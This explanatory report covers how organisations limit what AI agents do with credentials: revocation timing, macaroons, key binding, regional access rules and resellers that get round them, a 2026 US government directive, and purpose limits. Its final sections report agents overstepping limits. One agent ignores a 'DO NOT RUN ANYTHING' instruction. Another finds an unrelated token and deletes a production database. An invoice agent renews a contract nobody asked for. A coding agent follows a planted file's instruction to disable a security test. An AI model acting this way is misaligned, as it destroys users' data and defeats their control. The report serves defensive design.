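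Parakhin matches the four states of a standard protocol, MESI, to four states of a credential. A "modified" copy, which only one core may write to, corresponds to a permission whose holder may delegate it. An "exclusive" copy corresponds to a permission with a single holder, a "shared" copy to one that several agents hold, and an "invalid" copy to one that the issuer has revoked. The hardware also has brief in-between states, such as when a core has sent out a change and is waiting for the others to acknowledge it. During the corresponding period, an agent can still make unauthorised calls. An analysis that treats revocation as instantaneous leaves this period out.

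Parakhin acknowledges that the match isn't exact, because tokens can expire or run out of uses and MESI has no equivalent. But the comparison suggests four strategies, each with a limit on unauthorised operations. Below, v is the number of operations the agent performs per tick, the simulation's unit of time. The last column shows the results for one agent that updates sales records at 100 operations a tick and loses its authorisation at the start.

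| Strategy | When the agent loses access | Upper limit | Setting | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed lease | When the token expires | v × lifetime | 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Check on use | At the next periodic check | v × (network delay + check interval) | 1 + 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Immediate invalidation | When the issuer's message arrives | v × network delay | 5 ticks | 500 |
| Use limit | When the uses run out | Number of uses | 50 uses | 50 |

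Suppose a credential allows n operations, and the agent has used k of them when the issuer revokes its access. The agent can perform the remaining n − k, but the issuer will refuse its request for more. A faster agent reaches that refusal sooner but can't perform any more operations.

The agent in this simulation worked at a constant speed, so all ten runs of each strategy gave the same result and matched the formula exactly. The runs confirm the arithmetic, but they are not evidence about real networks. The results also depend heavily on the settings. The figure for checks on use assumes a network delay of one tick, while the figure for immediate invalidation assumes five. With a delay of five ticks for both, checks on use would allow 2,800 operations. The use limit does 120 times better than the lease because Parakhin set the limit at 50 uses and the lease at 60 ticks. A limit of 6,000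 uses would have done no better than the lease.

The ranking changes in the two other scenarios. In a bank's payment system, ten slower agents worked in a chain of delegation three levels deep. Immediate invalidation allowed 14.9 unauthorised operations on average, leases 29.9, the use limit 32.3 and checks on use 35.3. The leases lasted 120 ticks and the revocation came at tick 100, so they had only 20 ticks left. In the last scenario, software detected that an agent was behaving abnormally and revoked its access automatically. Checks on use did best, with 10.8 operations, followed by the use limit with 16.0 and immediate invalidation with 108.0. Leases allowed 2,950.8. They lasted 3,000 ticks but the simulation stopped after 300, so they would have allowed more in a longer run.

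Parakhin concludes that agents faster than about 10 operations a second should not hold time-limited credentials. The purchasing agent is right at that threshold, but the company can give its token both an expiry time and a use limit. The number of calls after withdrawal then cannot exceed whichever limit allows fewer. A slow agent needs the expiry time because one that runs once a quarter and makes 10 calls each time could take more than a year to finish a 50-use token. With a fresh five-minute token with 50 uses, an agent that makes more than one call every six seconds reaches the use limit before the token expires.

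### What a use limit costs and what it misses

If getting a new credential takes one tick, Parakhin puts the overhead at 2% when each credential allows 50 uses and 10% when it allows 10. The purchasing agent would need a new 50-use credential every five seconds.

A limit on uses also requires a reliable count. If the agent's own software keeps the count, anyone who takes over the agent can ignore it. If the supplier's service keeps it, the count is reliable there, but a token that three services accept needs either a shared counter or a separate allowance at each, and separate allowances of 50 add up to 150. Restarts are another risk. *Always-On Agents* describes how an agent restored from a saved state can send slightly different versions of its earlier requests, which the outside service treats as new. If the saved state includes the counter, restoring it may also return the count to an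 earlier value and give the agent extra uses.

The limit applies to each credential separately, so an agent with 20 tokens of 50 uses each can make 1,000 calls after withdrawal. It also counts every call equally, though a single order for the wrong factory equipment could cost more than 49 price checks. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could save the remaining uses for the most harmful actions, and that revoking an agent's access doesn't remove what it has already read. If one signature would be unacceptable, the company has to withhold permission to sign, because even a limit of one use would allow it.

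### One credential per task

Another approach is to issue a separate credential for each task. *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026) promotes its author's own design for doing this. The software that starts an agent asks a broker, a service that issues credentials, for the permissions the task needs. The broker checks the request against the maximum permissions allowed for the application and issues a token that lasts five minutes by default. The agent can renew the token a limited number of times, but never with wider permissions.

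For the purchasing agent, a task might be one order. The broker would then have a reason to check before every order whether the company still wants the work done, and it could refuse on 1 April if somebody had given it the end date. Surapani and colleagues favour a similar combination, in which an agent keeps one stable identity record but its permissions are narrow and short-lived. The company's inventory can then have one lasting entry for the agent instead of thousands for its tokens.

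Artis illustrates the benefit with 100 agents that finish each task in two minutes but hold 15-minute tokens. At 1,000 cycles a day per agent, this leaves a total of 21,666 hours in which a stolen token would still work after its task had ended. But an agent running two-minute cycles one after another can complete at most 720 a day, which lowers the total to 15,600 hours. The pattern's own five-minute tokens would reduce it to 3,600, and the broker would have to revoke each token as soon as its task ends to eliminate the rest.

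The broker is one more service that has to work before any task can start, and somebody has to decide which permissions each task needs. Artis argues that nobody can set an agent's permissions when deploying it, because nobody can predict which steps it will take. Knowing the task makes the steps easier to predict, but the software that starts the agent still can't predict them all. It may request too few permissions, leaving the agent stuck halfway through an order, or more than the order requires.

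### Binding a token to a private key

An expiry time limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, while key binding can make the stolen token useless from the start. DPoP, a standard for OAuth, works this way. The agent's software holds a private key, and the token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key. With each request, the software signs a proof containing the request's method and web address. The resource server checks that the proof matches the token, so someone who copied only the token can't use it.

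This would have made Drift's stolen tokens harder to exploit, but only if the attackers could not also copy the private keys. If a supplier stores tokens and keys in the same cloud environment, an intruder may get both. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) therefore proposes keeping agents' keys in hardware, as passkeys do for people, so that software can use a key but not export it. However, when a cloud platform moves the agent to another machine, the key stays behind, so the new machine needs its own key and a new token. The agent's software and every service it calls also have to support the scheme.

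Key binding doesn't stop the rightful holder from using a token. If the company withdraws access five minutes into a one-hour token's life, the purchasing agent still has its key and can make 33,000 calls before the token expires. An intruder who controls the agent's machine can also use the key to sign requests without copying it. As *AI Identity* (2026) notes, proof of possession doesn't determine which actions a token legitimately authorises, so an agent with permission to sign contracts can sign them with a valid proof.

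### Conditions inside a macaroon

A macaroon is a bearer token that carries a list of conditions, called caveats. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed it so that any holder can add a caveat and nobody can remove one. The design uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key, or recover the key from the code.

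Suppose the document system issues the purchasing agent a macaroon with three conditions. K is a secret that the document system keeps, and id is a random identifier:

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "time before 1 April")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "path within /supplies")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "action is read")

The agent receives the identifier, the three conditions and s₃, but none of the earlier codes. When it sends a request, the document system recomputes the chain from K and checks that it ends in s₃. It then tests every condition against the request. A request to read a price list in the supplies folder on 30 March passes. An attempt to change the same file fails, as does any request on 2 April.

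The agent can add a condition by using s₃ as the key for the next code, without contacting the document system. To remove "action is read" it would need s₂, which it can't work out from s₃. According to *AIP* (2026), only the issuer can narrow an OAuth token's scopes. A macaroon's holder could narrow it before every request, or before handing a copy to a sub-agent. If a macaroon contains two time limits, both have to hold, so it expires at the earlier one. Madden (2024) describes the same rule for macaroons used as OAuth tokens.

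But adding a condition doesn't change copies that already exist. If the company moves its end date from 1 April to 15 March, it can add the new date to the agent's macaroon, but copies of the old version keep working until 1 April. To stop them sooner, the company has to remove every copy or have the document system revoke the old version.

The conditions also depend on what the document system can check. In Birgisson and colleagues' design, the receiving service evaluates each condition in the context of the request. The document system can check the time, the path, the action and the sender's network address, though the address is weak evidence of where the agent is running. Conditions such as "do not sign contracts" or "only for restocking" are harder to enforce, because the system may not be able to tell whether a changed file is a contract, and nothing in an ordinary request proves its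 purpose.

Under the design's rules, the document system should refuse any request whose conditions it can't confirm, so the agent couldn't work at all. The easy fix is to let the agent label its own requests, for example with "purpose: restocking". The condition then has no effect, because an agent that misunderstands its task will attach the same label.

A service can't check every limit from the token and the current request alone. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, also from Fly.io, gives the example of a banking token with a maximum of $5. The bank can check a single payment against that maximum, but a monthly budget requires a running total that the token doesn't contain. *AIP* calls macaroon conditions too simple for time limits, budgets and restrictions on how an agent uses a tool. That is too sweeping, since Birgisson and colleagues include time limits in their worked examples and let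 each application define what its conditions mean. An application can therefore write a budget as a condition, but keeping the running total is still difficult.

A condition in the document system's macaroon can also require recent approval from another service, such as one the company runs. The agent gets proof of this approval, which is itself a macaroon, and sends both macaroons with its request to the document system. The document system can verify the proof without any record of what the company checked before issuing it. If each proof lasts one minute and the company sets an earlier end date in its own records, the agent can make at most 600 more calls. The company can therefore enforce its rule without sending it to the document system. However, its service can't check whether a file is a contract without access to the file, and if the service goes down, the agent loses access within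 a minute.

Macaroons take little computation but are awkward to run across many machines. To verify one, a machine needs the secret K, and any machine that has K can also create new macaroons. Fly.io therefore keeps these secrets in a small, isolated service. According to *Operationalizing Macaroons*, other machines reuse saved results for more than 98% of checks and follow a feed of revocations to discard results that are no longer valid. If a machine loses contact with the service for too long, it discards all its saved results.

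Madden lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use macaroons. The purchasing company can't turn its supplier's API key into a macaroon unless the supplier builds support for it. Even then, somebody has to write the conditions. Fly.io lets its customers restrict their own tokens, but *Operationalizing Macaroons* reports that they mostly don't.

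## Enforcing limits on where an agent may be used

The purchasing company's first rule is that the agent is for use in the EU only. Suppose the agent's software runs in a data centre in Frankfurt. An employee visiting São Paulo asks it to reorder printer paper, and the agent sends a Polish quotation to a translation service whose servers are in Virginia. Whether anyone has broken the rule depends on what the company meant by "use". The supplier can't tell whether the rule was broken, because it receives only an order from a Frankfurt address.

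### Five rules that people call geographic

An "EU only" rule could restrict where the request comes from, where the agent runs, where its data is processed, where the user is, or who the user is, including who owns the user's company. A server that receives a request has different evidence for each.

| Rule | What the receiving server can observe | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Where the request comes from | Network address of the last machine to send it | Whether the request started at that machine |
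| Where the agent runs | Cloud region, if the agent runs on the server's own platform; otherwise only the network address | The location of any machine outside that platform |
| Where data goes for processing | The region of the server's own machines | Where the agent sends its copy afterwards |
| Where the user is | Billing country and, if a person connects directly, their network address and device settings | The location of anyone giving an agent instructions |
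| Who the user is, or who owns the company | Identity documents, payment details and company records, if the provider has collected them | Whether the person in the documents is the one using the account, and who controls the company in practice |

Commercial databases match blocks of network addresses to countries. When a person shops on a website, the address is a fair guide to where the shopper is. When an agent does the shopping from a data centre in Frankfurt, the address points to Frankfurt whether the head of procurement is in Munich or Manila. An unattended agent may have no user at all when it sends a request, so the company has to decide who counts as the user: the person who set up the schedule, the person who reads the results or the company itself.

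A provider receives a network address with every request, but it usually looks at documents and payment details only when somebody opens an account. If a foreign investor buys the customer a year later, the provider's record won't show the new ownership until somebody checks again.

### Why a key works from any country

Suppose the company opened its supplier account in Germany, using a German address and payment card, and the supplier issued it a key. An engineer later copies the agent's configuration to a machine in Virginia. The supplier's service looks up the key, finds an active account and accepts the order. The account record correctly lists Germany as the billing country, but the lookup doesn't check where the order was sent from.

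To refuse the order, the supplier has to compare the network address each request comes from with a list of permitted addresses or countries. Many services offer this check, but it has no effect until the customer fills in the list. A signed token would not stop the engineer either. Binding the token to a private key would, but only if the key was in hardware that stayed in Frankfurt.

A list of exact addresses can also block an agent that is following the rule. If the cloud platform moves the job from Frankfurt to Dublin, the agent is still in the EU but has a new address. The usual fix is to send all the agent's traffic through a gateway, a machine with a fixed address that forwards requests. The supplier then sees only the gateway's address, so the company has to check for itself where the agent is running.

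### Anthropic's regional rules

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, issues its own keys and runs servers that receive the requests. This gives it a place to enforce its own rules, which the purchasing company doesn't have at its supplier, but Anthropic has still had trouble enforcing them.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require customers and their users to follow a supported-countries policy that excludes China and Russia. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) extended the restrictions to ownership, barring organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. Anthropic's stated reason is that governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that subsidiaries abroad face the same pressure.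 Anthropic also wanted to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, no major US AI company had made such a change before.

An API request contains no ownership information, and indirect ownership can be hard to work out even with all the records. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a German firm. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 36% of the German firm, which is below the threshold, but it controls the German firm through the holding company. The announcement gives no method for counting indirect stakes, but it bars companies whose ownership structures put them under control from unsupported regions, which suggests that the German firm is barred.

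In November 2026 several Russian outlets reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule was already in force, and that the May and November versions of the country list were identical. According to Meduza, the rule bars people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there and their employees anywhere, and companies in which people or organisations from there hold a controlling stake. A Russian citizen who lives in New Zealand and works for a New Zealand firm can therefore be allowed access, while a New Zealander who does the same job for a company registered in Moscow is barred.

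Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* adds that the restrictions cover the API and models that customers reach through cloud platforms and resellers. A customer's account may be with the cloud platform or reseller, in which case that company has the customer's documents and sees the original network address, and Anthropic depends on its checks.

### Resellers, and what is known of their scale

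Some resellers buy access to Claude outside China and relay requests from customers inside the country. Developers call these services "transfer stations". *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* explains that startups and other professional users prefer them because they provide more stable access. Anthropic's servers receive the reseller's key from the reseller's machine, so the traffic would look much like that of a legitimate software company whose agents serve hundreds of customers.

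Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic identified roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts linked to Chinese AI developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports that these accounts had over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The purchasing agent would reach the average of about 670 exchanges per account in 67 seconds, so volume alone would not distinguish such an account from a busy agent.

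DT Next also repeats a report that tens of thousands of resellers operate across China. Several publications have repeated the figure without explaining how the resellers were counted, so it is weak evidence of anything beyond a large market.

Revenue gives another rough measure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports an estimate from Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing. In the first nine months of 2026, 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion in revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. The estimate covers violations of every kind, so regional violations may account for only part of the total, but it leaves out customers Anthropic hasn't caught. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the total probably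 includes AI labs that train on Claude's responses, some of which could be in permitted countries.

The resellers charge as little as a tenth of the official rate, but they can read whatever passes through their machines. Tom's Hardware reports that they collect prompts and responses, which for a coding agent can include a company's source code and details of how its systems authenticate users. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany audited 17 such services and found that many substituted other models for the ones they advertised. On a medical test, one service's supposed Gemini 2.5 scored 37%, while the official version scored almost 84%.

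### Detection and possible mistakes

Anthropic checks network addresses and also looks for patterns across an account. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* summarises a Financial Times investigation, which reported that the company watches for signs such as the time zone of a user's computer and works with partners to find accounts that break its rules. China keeps the same time as Singapore and Western Australia, so a time zone check on its own would also flag customers in permitted places.

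The same investigation found that Chinese companies had used Claude through overseas subsidiaries and cloud providers. A subsidiary's staff may really be in Singapore, so a better location check would not necessarily catch them, and Anthropic needs to know who owns the subsidiary.

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a selfie, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggests, in research described by Tom's Hardware, that each new control has created a market for getting round it without reducing unauthorised use overall. It is easier to show that these markets exist than that overall use has not fallen. Users in China often complain of suspensions, so the controls do stop some people, but nobody outside the company has the figures to show whether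 total unauthorised use has risen or fallen.

The document checks may also have shut out people whom the policy allows, since it doesn't mention nationality. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa who used Claude for work. Anthropic blocked his account immediately after he uploaded his passport. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported similar bans. Results varied for users with Chinese passports. Some kept their access, but EconoTimes reports that one passed a review on 31 October and lost the account after a second on 12 November.

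These accounts come from the users themselves, and Anthropic had not commented on them when Meduza published its article. Anthropic told the user in Georgia by letter that its staff had reviewed a large number of signals, but it didn't name any, so the passport may not have been the only reason. Some of the users could also have worked for a company that the policy excludes. By 12 November Anthropic had published no total for identity checks or closures, so the error rate can't be estimated. But a passport is poor evidence for a rule about location, registration and ownership. A residence permit would be better evidence, though even that doesn't show where its holder is today.

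A mistaken ban stops an unattended agent just as a correct one does. If the agent runs on an employee's personal account, it stops when that employee fails an identity check. If the account is in the company's name, and the company has its registration and ownership records ready for an appeal, the dispute is at least about the company rather than the employee.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

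Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block access to both for foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

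The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor and that weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled the models anyway because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the definition behind the order excludes both citizens and lawful residents of the US, so Anthropic would have needed immigration records as well as a check of every user's passport. The definition also includes organisations incorporated outside the US, so the purchasing company would have lost access as a European company even if its head of procurement were American.

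Agents make the problem harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in its guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that compliance may have to cover API calls, internal tools and autonomous agents as well as people who log in. An American company might use one API key for an agent that answers questions from staff in six countries. Anthropic would receive every question under that key, and only the company could know who had asked it.

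Mistakes could also have had legal consequences. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. A check that was right 99.9% of the time would still misclassify 100,000 people in 100 million. Wrongly blocking an American would lose Anthropic some goodwill and revenue, but wrongly admitting a foreigner could break the law. Anthropic had no dependable check and no time to build one, so disabling the models for everyone was the safest way to comply.

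Siglia, a South African start-up, had 275 agents building digital products for its clients. TechCentral reports that Dewald van Staden, its technical co-founder, spent that Friday deploying new agents on Fable 5 and took Saturday off. On Sunday morning he found that all the agents had stopped. The order had reached Anthropic at 23:21 on Friday, South African time, so the agents had probably been idle for more than a day before he noticed. Van Staden had not broken any rules or changed any settings. An alarm triggered when the agents stopped producing work would have alerted him on Saturday, and a tested fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, which was still available, might have kept some of them running.

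Access came back in stages. In a second letter on 26 June, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 named US institutions. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the terms, which covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Selective access had become possible because the government was now using a list of organisations, which Anthropic could match to customer accounts without knowing each user's nationality.

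*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, which Lutnick also confirmed. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on its own services on 1 July, nearly 19 days after the order arrived. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait for those platforms to restore access. Mythos remained limited to approved organisations.

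Anthropic restored Fable with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block the technique that Amazon had found. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before, and Opus 4.8 answered those instead. Users received a notice when this happened, but an unattended agent may have nobody to read it. An operator who simply turned the agents back on could therefore have received some answers from Opus 4.8 without noticing.

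Lawyers disputed whether the order was valid. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department's published advice from 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Someone who sends Fable a prompt gets an answer but does not receive the model's weights, which are the numbers that make it work. However, a developer could use enough answers to train a rival model. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the government will probably argue that this amounts to releasing the technology, but the argument is unlikely to succeed. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

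Operators have reason to plan for another such order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US export-control agency, told a congressional hearing in July that companies now knew the agency had tools to limit the spread of models. He also testified that letters of this kind don't need the review by other departments that licence applications normally get (S&P Global, 2026). In TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks*, Hamilton Mann of the Artificial Integrity Institute contrasts the June order with most export controls, whose limits businesses know before they build anything. Customers can design around a limit they know about, but the only way to prepare for a sudden one is to know which of their agents depend on which model, and what each agent should do if that model becomes unavailable.

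### Region conditions in cloud policies

Cloud providers can enforce some location rules more reliably than Anthropic can, because they know where their own machines are. A customer can add conditions to a service account's access policy, and the platform checks them each time the account makes a request. But an administrator can easily choose a condition for the wrong location.

Amazon's cloud, for example, has a condition called `aws:RequestedRegion`, which checks which region a request is sent to. If the purchasing company permits only Frankfurt and Dublin, its agent can't read a database in Virginia. But an agent running in Virginia can still read a database in Frankfurt, because the destination is allowed. To control where the agent runs, the company needs a second condition on the network the request comes from, or a rule that stops anyone from starting its machines outside the EU.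 Google's and Microsoft's clouds also let customers restrict the regions in which they create resources.

Some cloud services, including parts of the login system, operate globally from one region, so administrators have to exempt them from the conditions or the agent may not work at all. A permitted request can also have effects in other regions. An agent with broad enough permissions could ask the storage service in Frankfurt to keep a second copy of its files in Virginia, and the conditions would allow it because the request goes to Frankfurt. The company has to forbid that kind of copying separately, or limit the regions that can receive a copy.

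### Data residency when the agent chooses its tools

Data-residency rules limit where an organisation may store or process data. They may come from a law, a contract or the organisation's own policy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets organisations send personal data outside the EU only if they meet certain conditions. The purchasing company's rule is stricter if it forbids such transfers altogether.

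Before a conventional program runs, someone can list the services that will receive its data, but an agent may choose a service halfway through a task. Suppose the purchasing agent reads a Polish quotation from the document system, finds a translation tool in a directory and sends it the text. The cloud provider's region conditions don't apply because the request goes to a different company. The document system does no further checks after it lets the agent read the file.

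The company can put a gateway between the agent and its tools:

1. A network rule blocks all the agent's outgoing traffic except to the gateway.
2. The agent asks the gateway to send text to the translation tool.
3. The gateway looks the tool up in a list of approved services and the regions where each one processes data.
4. If the region is outside the EU or unknown, the gateway refuses before sending anything.

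The order matters, because the company can't recall a document that the translation service has already received.

Somebody has to compile the list of where each tool processes data, mostly from contracts and the services' documentation. A tool's network address isn't enough, because a service may receive requests in Frankfurt and process them in Virginia, or hand them to a subcontractor. The list should also include the model. Unless the company runs the model on its own machines, every document the agent reads goes to the model's provider as part of a prompt. Some cloud services spread these requests over several regions to find spare capacity, so the company has to choose an option that keeps them in the EU.

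Text can also leave less obviously, as when an agent reads a confidential price list and then types one of the prices into a search tool. The gateway receives a short query with no sign of where the number came from. A strict solution is to allow the agent only EU tools from when it reads restricted data until the task ends and the company clears the agent's working memory. This also blocks tools that the agent could have used safely. A looser rule would need software that tracks which words came from which document, even after the model has paraphrased them.

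### The purchasing agent's three credentials

Suppose the company decides that "EU only" means the agent must run in the EU and its data must stay there, but employees may use it while traveling outside the EU. The agent's credentials differ in how much of this rule they can enforce.

| Credential | Can it require the agent to run in the EU? | Can it keep data in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's API key | Only indirectly, if the supplier checks network addresses | No |
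| Document system's tokens | Only indirectly, if the issuer or document system checks network addresses | No, once the agent has read a document |
| Cloud session | Yes, on the provider's own machines, with the right conditions | Only while the stock records stay in the provider's storage |

If an engineer moves the agent to Virginia and only the cloud session has a location condition, the agent loses the stock records but can still place orders. It might then reorder goods that the warehouse already has. Enforcing the rule on only one credential may therefore be worse than stopping the agent. If the issuer checks addresses only when it renews a token, the agent could also make up to 36,000 calls to the document system before the next check.

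The cloud provider knows where the company's machines are running, and the company can use this to protect the other two credentials. It keeps the supplier key and the refresh token in a gateway in Frankfurt that accepts requests only from the company's machines in the EU. The gateway adds the right credential to each request and forwards it, so the agent never holds a copy that somebody could move. If the supplier also accepts the key only from the gateway's address, a stolen copy won't work from anywhere else. However, the agent can't work when the gateway is down.

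To test the arrangement, a tester can run a copy of the agent on a machine outside the EU and have it request the supplier's price list, a document and a stock record. All three requests should fail because of the machine's location. The tester should also try the supplier key without going through the gateway. If that request succeeds, the supplier isn't checking addresses, and the rule depends on nobody copying the key.

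## Enforcing limits on what an agent may do with its access

The company's second rule is that the purchasing agent must not sign contracts. Keeping the agent in Frankfurt does not enforce this rule, and the document system's only write scope also permits signing. Even with a separate scope for signatures, the agent could commit the company in other ways. For example, it could use its supplier key to order a forklift that comes with a two-year maintenance plan, and the supplier would see an ordinary order.

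### Why a purpose is hard to check

A service can easily enforce the rule "this agent may place orders" by looking up the permissions recorded for the agent's key and comparing them with the request. The rule "this agent may place orders only to restock the warehouse" is harder to enforce because it depends on why the agent sent the request, and the request doesn't contain the reason.

Suppose the agent orders 40 boxes of printer paper because stock is low. A week later it sends the same order because it has misread an email. The two requests are identical, so if nothing has changed on the supplier's side, any check the supplier runs must give the same result both times. To tell the orders apart, the supplier would need more information, which the company has in its stock records.

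The company can therefore replace the purpose with a test that approximates it: the agent may order paper only when fewer than 50 boxes are left, at most 40 boxes at a time, and only to the warehouse's address. This test will block some orders the company would have wanted, such as extra paper before a large mailing, and allow some it wouldn't want, such as paper for a warehouse that is about to close. Someone has to decide which kind of mistake is worse when setting the limits.

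### OpenAI's invoice agent

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, gives an example much like the purchasing agent's second rule. An agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. It needs the service to finish its work, so it tries to pay for a renewal. The renewal is a new contract that nobody asked the agent to make, even if the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit.

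OpenAI expects an employee to recognise the new commitment and ask someone, and expects conventional software to stop because the renewal falls outside its rules. The expectation about software is slightly too optimistic, because software would also pay for a renewal if the bill matched an approved vendor and amount. But it wouldn't look for a subscription to renew, and an agent might.

The company could keep the rule "pay invoices, but don't renew contracts" in four places:

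| Where the company keeps the rule | What it might look like | What happens if the agent tries to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The signing service's terms let only named managers renew | The service may take the money, and the company can dispute it later |
| The agent's instructions | "Pay approved invoices. Never renew a subscription." | The agent will probably stop, but nothing blocks the payment if it doesn't |
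| The credential's permissions | A payment token for approved vendors, up to €500 | The payment goes through, because the vendor and amount are within the limits |
| A check on each action | The payment system pays only against a purchase order that a person has approved | The payment system holds the payment, unless an old order happens to cover it |

### Contract terms and Anthropic's subscription logins

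A contract can state a purpose in ordinary language, so it can express rules that no permission setting covers. The risk of a closed account or a lawsuit can give the other side a reason to comply, but the contract doesn't block a request that breaks it.

Anthropic's subscribers log in through OAuth to use its own applications, such as the coding agent Claude Code. Developers who build products on Claude are supposed to use API keys, but some third-party agents ran on their users' subscription logins. Anthropic's terms for Claude Code now forbid other developers from offering a Claude login in their applications, sending requests through their users' individual plans, or collecting and storing the login tokens. The plans' advertised usage limits assume "ordinary, individual usage", and an agent that works all night may use far more than a person would.

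In February 2026, Anthropic put in writing its ban on using subscribers' logins in third-party agents. Anthropic controlled both the rule and the servers, but the logins kept working in those agents for more than a month, until a technical cut-off in April. A subscriber whose agent logged in without trouble in March could easily have concluded that Anthropic allowed it.

The rule is hard to enforce partly because it depends on which program is using the token, while the token identifies the subscriber. Anthropic therefore needs evidence about the software itself. It can't rely on the form of the requests, because a third-party program can imitate Claude Code's. It also can't refuse all subscription logins from other companies' servers, because its terms let a platform host an unmodified copy of Claude Code and let subscribers sign in to it there.

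Anthropic also reserves the right to enforce these restrictions without notice, so an unattended agent that depends on such a login may stop while nobody is watching. Its operator should move it to an API key while the login still works.

### Rules that exist only in the agent's instructions

An operator can write or change an instruction in a minute. The instruction also reaches the model, the one component that may have information about why the agent is acting. A model told never to renew a subscription will often recognise a renewal even when the vendor calls it an "account refresh", which a payment token can't do. Operators should therefore write the instruction, but nothing forces the model to comply with it, and the model reads it alongside everything else in its working text, including documents and replies from tools.

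OpenAI describes a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug. A file in the project tells the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The agent may follow the file instead of the developer, and OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense". It recommends that the code repository block such changes and that the agent have permission to propose a fix but not to merge it. The agent may still waste time on a bad change, but it can't put the change into production.

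An agent can also lose an instruction during a long task. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so software for long-running agents often replaces older text with a summary, which may leave out a rule. In 2026 an email agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, lost its instruction to ask before acting. A mailbox login works with or without such an instruction, so software outside the model should enforce any rule that must last through a long task.

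Software outside the model can fail as well. The maker of the coding tool Cursor advertises its Plan Mode as limiting the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes a December 2025 case in which the agent acknowledged a user's instruction, "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits.

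### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane's own company lost its database four months later. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. By Crane's account, it went like this:

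1. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match, and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
2. It searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent Railway a single deletion request with that token. Railway's service accepted it without asking for confirmation.
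4. The volume turned out to hold the production database, and the backups attached to the volume disappeared with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

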